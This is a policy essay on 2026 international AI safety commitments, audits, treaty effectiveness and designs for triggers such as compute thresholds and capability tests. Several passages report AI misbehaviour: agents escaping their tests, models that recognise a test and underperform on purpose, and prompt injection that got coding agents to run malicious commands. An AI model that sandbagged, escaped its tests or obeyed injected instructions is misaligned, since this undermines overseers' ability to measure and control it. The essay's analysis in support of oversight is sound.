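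Scores based on disclosure can misrepresent what a company does. A company that guards its model weights well but says little about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero, while one that publishes an impressive policy and ignores it could score well. The researchers could not tell these cases apart without access to the companies, so outside review has to involve more than reading what companies publish.

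The Hiroshima framework makes reports somewhat easier to compare because every participant answers the same questions. It grew out of a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023, and the OECD published the first 20 or so reports in April 2025. OECD staff have since compared the answers, but these are self-reported, and developers can decline to take part.

### The summits of 2026

Developers' promises in New Delhi to test models in more languages are modest but useful, because the UN Panel has since published relevant evidence. In a brief on capacity-building released on 22 November 2026, the Panel reported that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean. A reviewer could ask each signatory which of those languages it has tested since February and what it found.

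The following day, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes Guterres calling on member states to "begin discussions" on a framework that would include independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. His call did not commit any government to anything, and he leaves office at the end of December.

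The Paris Call gained signatures quickly. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories on the first day, 9 November. Two weeks later, French President Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on the declaration, and a French safety group complained that it lacked effective means of enforcement.

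The text was still changing after the first signatures. In the version that the Canadian government published, the signatories stress that results are urgently needed in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The version that the Dutch government published the next day adds verification. The addition is welcome, but neither version assigns the task to anyone. The signatories also mention the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima process as groundwork, but they don't ask whether companies had kept their earlier promises.

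In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the developers that signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on human-centred AI in Britain, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The principles add to many overlapping declarations, so a company can draw attention to the newest one while outsiders are still working out how to check the previous one.

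### An audit that the public may never see

The White House accord comes closest to a working system of review. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment and makes sure they do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor assesses them again. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

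The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six companies, which then agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

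Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. This is normal in financial auditing, where auditors need a licence and can lose it, but AI auditing has no comparable profession. The auditors will report to the board, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish the results. A company could therefore fail its audit without any customer, government or scientist finding out.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Public opinion could put some pressure on companies. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). But voters and customers can punish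 a company only for failures they know about.

If the six companies published even a summary of each audit in a common format, the UN Panel could compare the results with its own evidence. Its September brief described agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests, which the first layer should prevent. A later brief could report whether such incidents had become rarer at companies with good audits. If they had not, either the audits or the promised controls would be too weak.

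### A permanent record of harm

Audits cover what happens inside a developer. In *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, Venturini and Meira (2026), who work for the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, call for the UN to collect evidence from the people AI affects. They accept that the UN Panel is indispensable, but argue that science moves more slowly than the harm and misses much of it. For example, a data centre does far more damage where water is scarce, and local people will notice that damage before researchers publish anything.

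Venturini and Meira therefore propose a second, permanent mechanism beside the UN Panel to document harms. Community groups, journalists, trade unions and independent researchers would supply the evidence, with shared standards and stable funding. Formal channels would bring that evidence into international decisions before academics had reached a consensus. Venturini and Meira think this may not require a new institution, because UN human rights bodies already receive evidence and issue recommendations, and could make AI a permanent part of their work.

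One of those bodies already imposes something close to a duty to respond. In the Universal Periodic Review, governments examine every UN member's human rights record about every five years and make recommendations. The state under review must say which recommendations it accepts. Other governments could ask a state with frontier developers what it had done about a documented harm, and the answer would go on the public record.

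The review has serious limits for this purpose. It examines governments rather than companies, and states often accept vague recommendations and set aside precise ones. The US government has the most influence over frontier developers, but it did not appear for its own review in November 2025, so the procedure cannot be relied on to reach it.

The evidence would also vary in quality. A community may know what happened to it and still be unable to show that an AI system caused it. Well-organised groups would submit more cases than people without lawyers or internet access, so the number of reports from a country would be a poor measure of the harm done there. The mechanism would need staff to check submissions and give companies a chance to reply. The record could then serve as an early warning, and the UN Panel could investigate patterns in it.

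Aneja and Gupta, writing for the Global Network Initiative, make similar demands. They want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Global Dialogue. They also suggest that delegates separate questions that still need discussion from well-documented harms, and set clear expectations of companies and governments on those harms. This separation would help a reviewer identify which promises the evidence is strong enough to test.

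### One body or two

The UN Panel could, in theory, grade governments and companies itself. It already has 40 experts, a secretariat and an annual report, and a second body would need money that the UN may not find. Using the Panel would also spare governments another long negotiation over who should sit on a new body.

But declaring that a named company had broken its promise would stretch the experts' non-prescriptive mandate considerably. Google, Meta and Microsoft have each signed the White House accord or the Paris Call, so experts who work for them would have to recuse themselves from reviewing their employers, and perhaps their employers' competitors. Governments that were rated poorly could retaliate at the 2027 review. Companies might also become less willing to share data with scientists who were about to assess them.

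Other fields usually assign expert assessment and compliance review to separate bodies, as the ozone treaty does with its expert panels and its Implementation Committee. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) both writes standards and grades countries on how well they meet them, but it is not a scientific body, so it has no scientific assessment whose reputation it must protect.

A separate review body for AI would establish whether each signatory had kept its promise, and the UN Panel would assess whether keeping it made models safer. The Panel's mandate allows this because the experts have already proposed a brief on how well governance instruments work. If the reviewers found that all six American companies had hired auditors and passed, while the scientists found that models were still escaping from tests, the two findings together would show that the promise needed to be stricter. Neither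 would show this alone.

The review body could be separate from the UN. The OECD could add outside checks to the Hiroshima reports, or the international network of government AI testing institutes could provide inspectors, as governments do for the FATF. The institutes have the technical skills, but their governments may be reluctant to embarrass one of their own companies, so inspectors from other countries should lead each review. Developing countries would have little say in either arrangement, so most UN members might be less willing to accept the grades.

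The UN Panel and the review body could also ignore each other. The governments that set up the review body could prevent this by requiring it to consider each UN Panel report within, say, three months and to explain publicly whether it will change what it checks in response. The UN Panel could use the published reviews as evidence in its next report without a change to its mandate.

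## What the record shows about which links change behaviour

A body that published reviews of AI commitments would rely mainly on oversight and transparency. The largest comparison of treaties so far, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, PNAS, 2022), casts doubt on both.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

Hoffman's team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They kept 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties statistically. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to pool, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

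The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). They then pooled these figures by policy field and tested which treaty features were associated with better results.

Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. In the other five fields (the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no measurable effect overall. Some treaties may have done harm. The studies linked the Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect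 few consequences for breaking them.

The team also compared four mechanisms in the five weaker fields. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties with enforcement did better. Under these treaties, a court, committee or other legal authority can impose a specific sanction, such as a fine or expulsion from a treaty body. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement.

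Smaller groups of countries seemed to negotiate more effective treaties. Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Effects were largest around the time of signing, smaller at ratification and undetectable once a treaty had entered into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that governments' influence on one another during negotiations may matter more than the law does afterwards. But governments may also sign after they have begun to change their policies, in which case the treaty did not cause the change.

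### Objections to the synthesis

A Z-statistic depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of the estimate. If a study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5 points, its Z-statistic is 4. If another finds a cut of 20 per cent, with a standard error of 10 points, its Z-statistic is only 2, although the second treaty may have cut pollution ten times as much. Trade economists have decades of detailed data, so trade treaties may score well partly because the estimates are precise. Even with these data, economists disagree about the World Trade Organization's effect on trade. The first study found no significant effect, and later ones had conflicting results.

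"No measurable effect" also covers treaties whose effects nobody could measure well. Every country has joined the ozone treaty, so researchers have no non-members to compare with members. The evidence that it worked comes largely from production records and air samples, which a synthesis of this kind mostly leaves out.

Later research on climate treaties conflicts with the result for the environment. In *International environment agreements and emissions reduction*, Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) studied up to 197 countries from 1990 to 2020. They used data from before ratification to estimate what each country would have emitted without the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and compared that with actual emissions. They found that ratifying Kyoto significantly reduced carbon dioxide emissions. Two earlier studies each put the reduction at 7 per cent, but a third, of 12 EU countries,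 found none.

The Kyoto result is not decisive. Nguyen and colleagues treat China as a ratifier from 2002, although the protocol did not limit China's emissions. They also write that every country ratified the protocol, but the United States never did. They find no clear effect for the Doha Amendment, which set new targets for 2013–2020. The amendment entered into force on the last day of that period, so its legal force could hardly have changed what countries did.

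The result on enforcement also has exceptions. Manchin and Santi (2022) studied trade agreements with clauses on labour standards, the environment, and civil and political rights, using data on more than 180 countries. They compared signatories with a weighted mix of other countries that had previously followed a similar path. Neither binding nor non-binding clauses brought consistent improvements. World Commerce Review's *Non-trade objectives in trade agreements* reports only one significant change for enforceable clauses on labour and civil rights, which was a decline in workers' representation. A sanction may achieve little if governments rarely use it. American unions complained in 2008 that Guatemala was breaking the labour clauses of a trade agreement, and the case ended in 2017 with a ruling against the United States.

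The line between transparency and enforcement is also unclear. The team's research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, mentioned "naming and shaming" alongside fines as a way to encourage compliance. The Financial Action Task Force's grey list combines publicity with a loss of capital, so it could count as either. The synthesis did not test the list because the FATF's recommendations are not a treaty.

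There is some evidence that reporting can work on its own. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied governments' reports to the UN committee on discrimination against women and found that reporting significantly improved respect for women's rights, according to *The Future of Human Rights Scholarship* (2018). They measured what governments had reported, whereas Hoffman's team compared treaties by the mechanisms they contained. A reporting duty that governments take seriously may therefore be useful even if the average one is not.

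### When governments listen to scientists

Research on treaties starts from promises governments have already made. A group at Harvard studied an earlier step, asking why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest. Cash, Clark and Alcock examined water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts in the Pacific and southern Africa, and fisheries in the North Atlantic. *Volcano alert level systems* reports that the group's work drew on more than 30 case studies.

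The researchers concluded that advice needs three qualities to have influence. It must be credible, meaning that its users trust the science; salient, meaning that it is relevant to a decision they face; and legitimate, meaning that they think the process was fair and took their interests into account. Audiences judge these qualities differently, and improving one can damage another. If government delegates edit a summary, for example, ministers may find it more legitimate while scientists find it less credible.

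Clark, Mitchell and colleagues add in *Information as Influence* that an institution can affect all three through its rules on who takes part, how it frames the problem and what it covers. Mitchell, Clark and Cash found in a book of case studies, ranging from acid rain to climate forecasts in Zimbabwe, that assessments were particularly likely to change behaviour if scientists, policymakers and other users kept in contact throughout. The UN Panel has had little such contact with governments.

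These findings are useful for designing an assessment but hard to test. Researchers usually know whether an assessment was influential before they judge how salient or legitimate it was, so they may see more of these qualities in the influential ones.

Recent work on the IPCC supports the Harvard group's conclusions with similar methods. For *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025) held interviews and roundtables to advise a planned scientific panel on antimicrobial resistance. Of the 28 IPCC participants and researchers they invited, 14 took part, and the paper also draws on more than 40 earlier interviews. Hughes and colleagues concluded that those who must act on findings should help to produce them. They also recommend linking the panel to the related negotiations by designing the two together, so that governments are accountable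 to the findings. They accept that this link brings politics into the science. But they studied people close to one prominent panel and did not compare it with panels that failed.

*Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security*, a study of regional centres that supply satellite data for water management, supports the same conclusion. It attributes the centres' legitimacy to their location in respected regional institutions, and their credibility to their work with leading scientists. The resulting trust helped bring together agencies that had long guarded their data. AI companies have stronger commercial reasons for secrecy, so trust alone would probably achieve less with them.

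### Experts inside ministries

The political scientist Peter Haas put more weight on people than on reports. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. When officials are uncertain, they turn to these experts for advice. Some take posts in ministries, where they can turn their shared beliefs into policy.

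Haas tested this idea in 1989 by comparing Mediterranean countries' support for the Mediterranean Action Plan, a 1970s agreement against marine pollution. He found the most support where marine scientists had gained influence in government, as in Algeria and Egypt. The specialists who carry radiation findings from one body to the next form a similar network. AI researchers are less united, since they still disagree about how dangerous the most capable models are and what governments should do about them.

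The Mediterranean evidence has two problems. Governments choose their own experts, so a minister who already wanted cleaner water may have appointed marine scientists for that reason. New policies also do not guarantee cleaner water. In 2002, Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues compared 14 international regimes (sets of rules and institutions for dealing with a shared problem) and classed the Mediterranean plan as ineffective.

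### Comparing environmental regimes

Miles and colleagues judged each regime against what would probably have happened without it and against the best result governments could have achieved. They rated the ozone treaty as effective and the International Whaling Commission as ineffective. According to *Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (Böhmelt, 2026), the two central factors were the structure of the problem and the design of the organisation, including whether it could monitor governments and enforce the rules.

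In 2011, Underdal, Helmut Breitmeier and Oran Young compared these results with a second database of 23 environmental regimes. They found that regimes generally made a difference, and that decision rules, knowledge of the problem and the distribution of power helped explain how large it was. Both databases depend on experts' estimates of what would have happened without the regime, which nobody can observe.

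Böhmelt used measured air pollution instead. The study compared performance ratings for six international environmental organisations with levels of fine particles in the countries where they worked from 2008 to 2018. Countries had slightly cleaner air when the organisations active there performed better. The predicted level was about 26.3 micrograms per cubic metre at the worst performance and 25.5 at the best, a difference of 3 per cent.

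Organisations with more freedom from governments also did better in Böhmelt's analysis, which seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues' advice to involve governments closely. The two are compatible if governments help choose the questions and then leave the experts to answer them, but neither study tested that arrangement.

Governments also evaluate their own treaties. *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement* (Selin and Selin, 2026) compares how the parties to seven treaties on ozone, persistent pollutants, mercury and climate do so. The parties agree on aims, choose indicators, assess whether the treaty caused any change, and may then revise the rules. They have their own interests at every step. A government that expects to look bad on one indicator can argue for another, so the choice of indicator for AI would be political even if scientists proposed it.

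### Why cause is hard to establish

States tend to join agreements they already mean to keep. Suppose ten governments sign a treaty requiring outside tests of AI models, and eight had already drafted such a law. Two years later, nine of the ten require tests, compared with two of ten governments that did not sign. Someone who simply compared the two groups would credit the treaty with seven extra laws, when it probably produced one.

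In 2000, Simmons found that governments which had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments mostly kept to it. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that much of the rule's apparent effect disappeared once she accounted for the kind of government that signed. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and a co-author disputed von Stein's statistical method and argued that a treaty can both attract willing governments and hold them to their promise later. Their theoretical point seems right, because a later government may want to break a promise that its predecessor made willingly.

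Adam Chilton and Eric Posner argue that earlier studies of human rights treaties overlooked that almost every state has ratified most of these treaties and that human rights records have improved over time anyway. A researcher could easily mistake that improvement for an effect of the treaties.

Governments also build strong links where the problem is easier. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade rules are enforceable because each country gains from access to the other's market and can withdraw its own concessions if the other breaks the rules. A government gains nothing comparable when another government respects the rights of its own citizens. Some of the apparent benefit of enforcement may therefore come from the kind of problem on which governments accept it. Conversely, if negotiators add sanctions because they expect cheating,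 enforcement will look less effective than it is.

High compliance proves little either, because governments, like AI companies, can promise what they would have done anyway.

Links may also change behaviour through domestic politics. The World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad in 2010. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports on interviews in four rich countries after 11 months and again after four years. Both times, most interviewees said the code had not significantly changed policy. The study points to three conditions for success: governments must see an advantage in acting, institutions must promote compliance or penalise failure, and well-funded campaigners must press for implementation. In the Netherlands, campaigners and judges turned an IPCC range into a binding target. Comparing countries inside and outside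 a treaty can miss such effects, because campaigners in both can use the same scientific report.

The two decisions on chlorpyrifos in 2025 come closest to a controlled comparison, because largely the same governments considered the same pesticide under different rules on voting and opting out.

Most rows in the table below differ in many ways besides the link, so a good result in the last column does not prove that the link caused it.

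| Arrangement | Receiving body | Decision rule | Right to refuse | Review | Consequence | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel's annual report | Global Dialogue | Takes no decisions | Nothing to refuse | None | None | Independent testing missing from the areas of convergence in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement stocktake | Climate conference | Consensus | Each government sets its own pledge | Technical experts | Publicity | Pledges would cut emissions by 11–15 per cent by 2035; the latest 1.5°C benchmark is 45 |
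| Ozone treaty adjustment | Meeting of the Parties | Consensus, or two thirds with a majority in both groups of countries | Only by leaving the treaty | Implementation Committee | Help, caution or suspended treaty rights | 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances phased out |
| Stockholm chemical ban | Conference of the parties | Consensus, or three quarters | Yes; 18 parties are bound only if they accept | Compliance procedure since 2023 | Mainly advice and help | All 25 recommended chemicals listed, some with many exemptions |
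| Rotterdam consent list | Conference of the parties | Consensus | No opt-out, but any party can veto | Compliance committee | Advice, help or publicity | Two of ten recommended listings approved in 2025 |
| Codex food standard | Codex Commission | Consensus, or a simple majority | Yes, with a scientific justification | WTO panel, if a country complains | Retaliatory tariffs | The EU kept its hormone ban and bore the tariffs |
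| Radiation dose limit | IAEA, EU and national regulators | Each body's own | Yes, until it becomes law | National regulators | Penalties under national law | The EU adopted the 1990 limit; the United States kept a higher one |
| EU qualified alert | AI Office | Majority of the expert panel to send; the Office decides | The Office can close it; companies must comply with measures | Evaluation by the AI Office | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No alert announced by early December 2026 |
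| FATF evaluation | FATF plenary | Consensus | No legal duty to comply | Officials from other countries | Grey list and lost capital | Many countries changed their laws; effect on money laundering unknown |
| Seoul commitments on AI | None | Each company decides | Yes | None | Publicity | 12 of 20 companies had published frameworks by December 2025 |

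## Designing triggers for AI: thresholds, uncertain evidence and delay

Under most of the arrangements in the table, governments or officials decide whether to act on a finding after they receive it. With a trigger, governments make that decision in advance. This is hard to do for AI because measurements of AI models are uncertain and the models change faster than treaty bodies meet.

### What a finding would have to say

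The UN Panel's finding that safety assurance depends largely on developers' goodwill could not trigger an obligation as it stands, because it identifies no model or developer and sets no threshold for action. To trigger an obligation, a finding would have to specify which version of which model it concerns, what condition that version met, which test or record establishes this, and how confident the assessors are.

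A hypothetical trigger could be this finding: "Two accredited testers, working separately, found that the version of model X released on 1 March completed the agreed simulated attack on a company network, without human help, in at least 10 of 20 attempts." Governments would already have agreed on the response, such as requiring the developer to admit further testers within ten days.

Anthropic has a trigger of its own, and people already disagree about whether the company has met it. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI's automation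 of the research is the cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document American companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's report on the company and concluded that it had already crossed the threshold.

METR's estimate could support either view. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR put progress at Anthropic at about twice the historical rate but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Readers also cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

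Governments would need to agree in advance who decides whether a threshold has been crossed, and by what rule, when the range of estimates includes it. They could use the middle estimate, or require the developer to show that it is still below the threshold.

### Five candidate triggers

| Trigger | Who can measure it | How a developer could game it | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
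| Training compute | Developers, cloud companies, and regulators who track chips | Move computation to a stage that the rule does not count | Within months, as training methods improve |
| Measured capability | Outside testers, if they have access | Train the model on similar tests, or let it underperform | Within months, as models reach the top of the scale |
| Serious incidents | Developers, victims and regulators | Fail to report, or dispute the cause | Slowly, but the harm comes first |
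| Failed safeguards | Outside testers | Repair only the weaknesses that testers look for | Whenever attackers find a new method |
| Expert judgement | A panel voting under fixed rules | Influence appointments, or withhold data | Slowly, if the membership changes |

Training compute, the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, is the easiest trigger to measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds that most rely on compute, partly because the chips used for training are physical goods with few suppliers. But the proposed thresholds differ widely. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10^21 operations, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Robert Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25. President Biden's executive order on AI used 10^26, which is 100,000 times the lowest figure.

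Any such threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve. Miotti and Wasil want governments to review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months. Researchers also disagree about whether to count the computation used to run a model or to improve it after its initial training. If the rule excluded this computation, a developer could shift work to those stages and stay below the threshold.

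Measured capability is closer to what governments are worried about. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which testers would expect a model to succeed half the time. They measure length by estimating how long a skilled person would take on each of more than 200 tasks, mostly in software. They then run the model on every task, usually six times, and plot its success rate against task length to find the time horizon.

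METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. The estimate also depends on which tasks the testers choose. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although neither model had changed. If a legal threshold were based on these estimates, such a revision could move a model across it.

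The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the figure for any one model. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the rate of growth changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A trigger has to apply to a particular model, so it would depend on the less reliable figure.

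Models are also becoming too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the same difficulty with tests of hacking ability. The institute limits how much text a model may read and write during each task. Without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time horizon. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

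A trigger that applied only when a company released a new model would miss some changes. The UK institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that a model able to recognise a test could also hide a dangerous capability by performing worse on purpose, whether or not someone instructed it to.

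A trigger based on serious incidents would not depend on predicting harm. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases of incidents, and Scholefield and colleagues want to require companies to report harm and enable citizens to report it too. They argue that the public may support strict rules only after seeing concrete damage. But a company that reports honestly would trigger obligations that a secretive rival avoids, so governments would have to penalise concealment more heavily than the incident itself. Developers of models with downloadable weights may also not know how people are using those models.

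Failed safeguards are a promising trigger because they can be found before anyone is hurt, and they show the developer what to repair. The UN Panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in material read by widely used AI coding agents, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. Governments could set a maximum success rate for an agreed set of attacks. They would have to renew the set often and keep part of it secret, or developers would block only those attacks.

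Expert judgement can cover dangers that nobody thought to list, as the EU's qualified alerts do, but it makes an obligation harder for companies to predict and easier for them to contest. Since each trigger has a different weakness, it makes sense to combine them, using an easily applied measure to select models for attention and a more careful one to decide what happens to them.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

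The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose combines triggers in this way. It is "conditional" because developers may continue unless auditors find an unacceptable risk. It would work as follows:

1. A network of government AI safety institutes sets a compute threshold, decides how to calculate it and revises it over time. The institutes may add other measures.
2. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing power they use. Governments also trace chip sales, look for unreported data centres and carry out inspections.
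3. The institutes or other public bodies test each model above the threshold while the developer is still building it. They can examine at least part of its internal workings.
4. Accredited private auditors check whether the developer protects the model from theft, manages risks properly and has a culture in which staff take safety seriously.
5. The institutes may also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.
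6. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, governments must make sure that the developer pauses.

The design is sensible because crossing the compute threshold leads only to audits. If the institutes set the threshold too low, some harmless models undergo unnecessary tests, but no developer has to stop work just for crossing it.

The proposal is least specific about its last step, where the most important decision is made. Scholefield and colleagues leave the level of the compute threshold to further research and do not define an unacceptable risk. They also don't explain how a pause would end or what would happen if two institutes disagreed. Disagreement is likely, because for security reasons an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth. Others would have to trust its results, even when an unfavourable result would damage one of that country's most valuable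 companies.

The treaty would ideally cover military models as well, and Scholefield and colleagues think it would need both the United States and China. The provisions give the UN Panel no role, and the Panel's mandate excludes military uses. Governments could still oblige the institutes to reconsider the threshold for civilian models after each Panel report.

### Weak tests and missing risk models

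The institutes would have to base a pause on tests that are still immature. Small changes in the wording of an instruction can alter a model's score considerably. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK institute has said evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe.

The researcher Luca Righetti adds that a test can be better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that cannot answer hard biology questions is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but a model that can answer them is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers to pause development, then designing a test to produce it. One example is a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be much more convincing than a quiz but would take longer.

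Miotti and Wasil would put the burden of proof on developers, as regulators do in other high-risk industries, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. That burden would give developers a reason to share test results they might otherwise withhold.

In other industries, engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. Since the 1970s, nuclear safety specialists have broken a possible disaster down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each, and combined those probabilities. If a pump fails once in 100 years of operation and its backup fails one in every 100 times it is needed, both fail about once in 10,000 years, provided the failures are unrelated.

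*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why this method fits AI poorly. The method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose models operate in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported no consensus on the best method, although the EU's code of practice asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling.

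Some researchers give broad bands of risk instead of a single probability. Others use Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects whose probabilities analysts revise as test results and incidents come in. These networks need many estimates from experts, who often misjudge how certain they should be. Competent teams could therefore arrive at very different figures, and nobody could show which was right, so governments would be unwise to write a trigger such as "a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe". A condition that testers can observe, such as a completed attack or a failed safeguard, would be much easier to apply.

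### Acting before the evidence is clear

Better methods will take time that governments may not have. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers can make major decisions now without enough evidence, or wait for it and find it is too late to intervene. The panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable, and points to harder tests and continued monitoring after release.

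Governments do not always need proof of harm before they act. Under a simple decision rule, they should act when the probability of harm, multiplied by the loss that acting would avoid, exceeds the cost of acting. To take invented figures, if keeping a dangerous model off the market would avoid €10 billion of damage, and holding back any model costs €2 billion in lost sales and benefits, then holding a model back is worthwhile when the probability that it is dangerous is above 20 per cent, because 20 per cent of €10 billion is €2 billion.

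The "loss avoided" includes only damage that the measure would prevent. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withdrawing this one may prevent little damage. The rule also favours waiting when better evidence will arrive soon and any harm in the meantime is reversible.

The rule's main weakness is that a very small probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify almost anything, and experts know least about the probability. The costs and benefits also fall on different people. A developer in California would bear most of the cost of a delay, while hospitals in other countries might be spared an attack. The developer's home government could apply the rule honestly and still reach a different answer from those countries' governments.

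### How false alarms weaken a positive finding

The probability in the rule depends on more than the accuracy of the test. In another invented example, testers examine 1,000 versions of AI models, of which 20 are dangerous. Their test identifies 90 per cent of the dangerous versions but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Group | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
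|---|---|---|---|
| All versions | 20 | 980 | 2 per cent |
| Positive on one test | 18 | 98 | 16 per cent |
| Positive on two independent tests | 16 | 10 | 62 per cent |

Although the test is right nine times out of ten, 98 of its 116 positive results are false alarms, because harmless versions are much more common than dangerous ones. A version that tests positive once therefore has a 16 per cent probability of being dangerous. Holding it back would cost €2 billion and avoid an expected loss of €1.6 billion, so one positive result is not enough. A second positive result raises the probability to 62 per cent and the expected loss avoided to €6.2 billion, so governments should then hold the version back.

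This calculation is valid only if errors in the two tests are unrelated. If both teams used the same questions, the second result would add little. Testers should therefore use different methods and ideally work for different institutions.

A compute threshold can also make a positive result more likely to be correct. Suppose it narrowed the 1,000 versions to 100 and still included all 20 dangerous ones. The same test would then produce 18 correct alarms and 8 false ones, so 69 per cent of the positive results would be correct. The threshold would do harm if it excluded a dangerous version trained with little compute.

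In this example, only 2 of the 884 versions that pass the test are dangerous. But if some models recognised the test and hid what they could do, so that testers caught only half of the dangerous versions, 10 dangerous versions would pass. Governments should therefore treat a pass as temporary, particularly for models that have behaved differently when they appeared to recognise a test.

### What a delay costs

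Even an accurate finding loses value the longer the response takes. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months and the link takes *L* months to produce a rule, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) before the rule applies. With a doubling time of six months and a delay of 12 months, for example, it quadruples.

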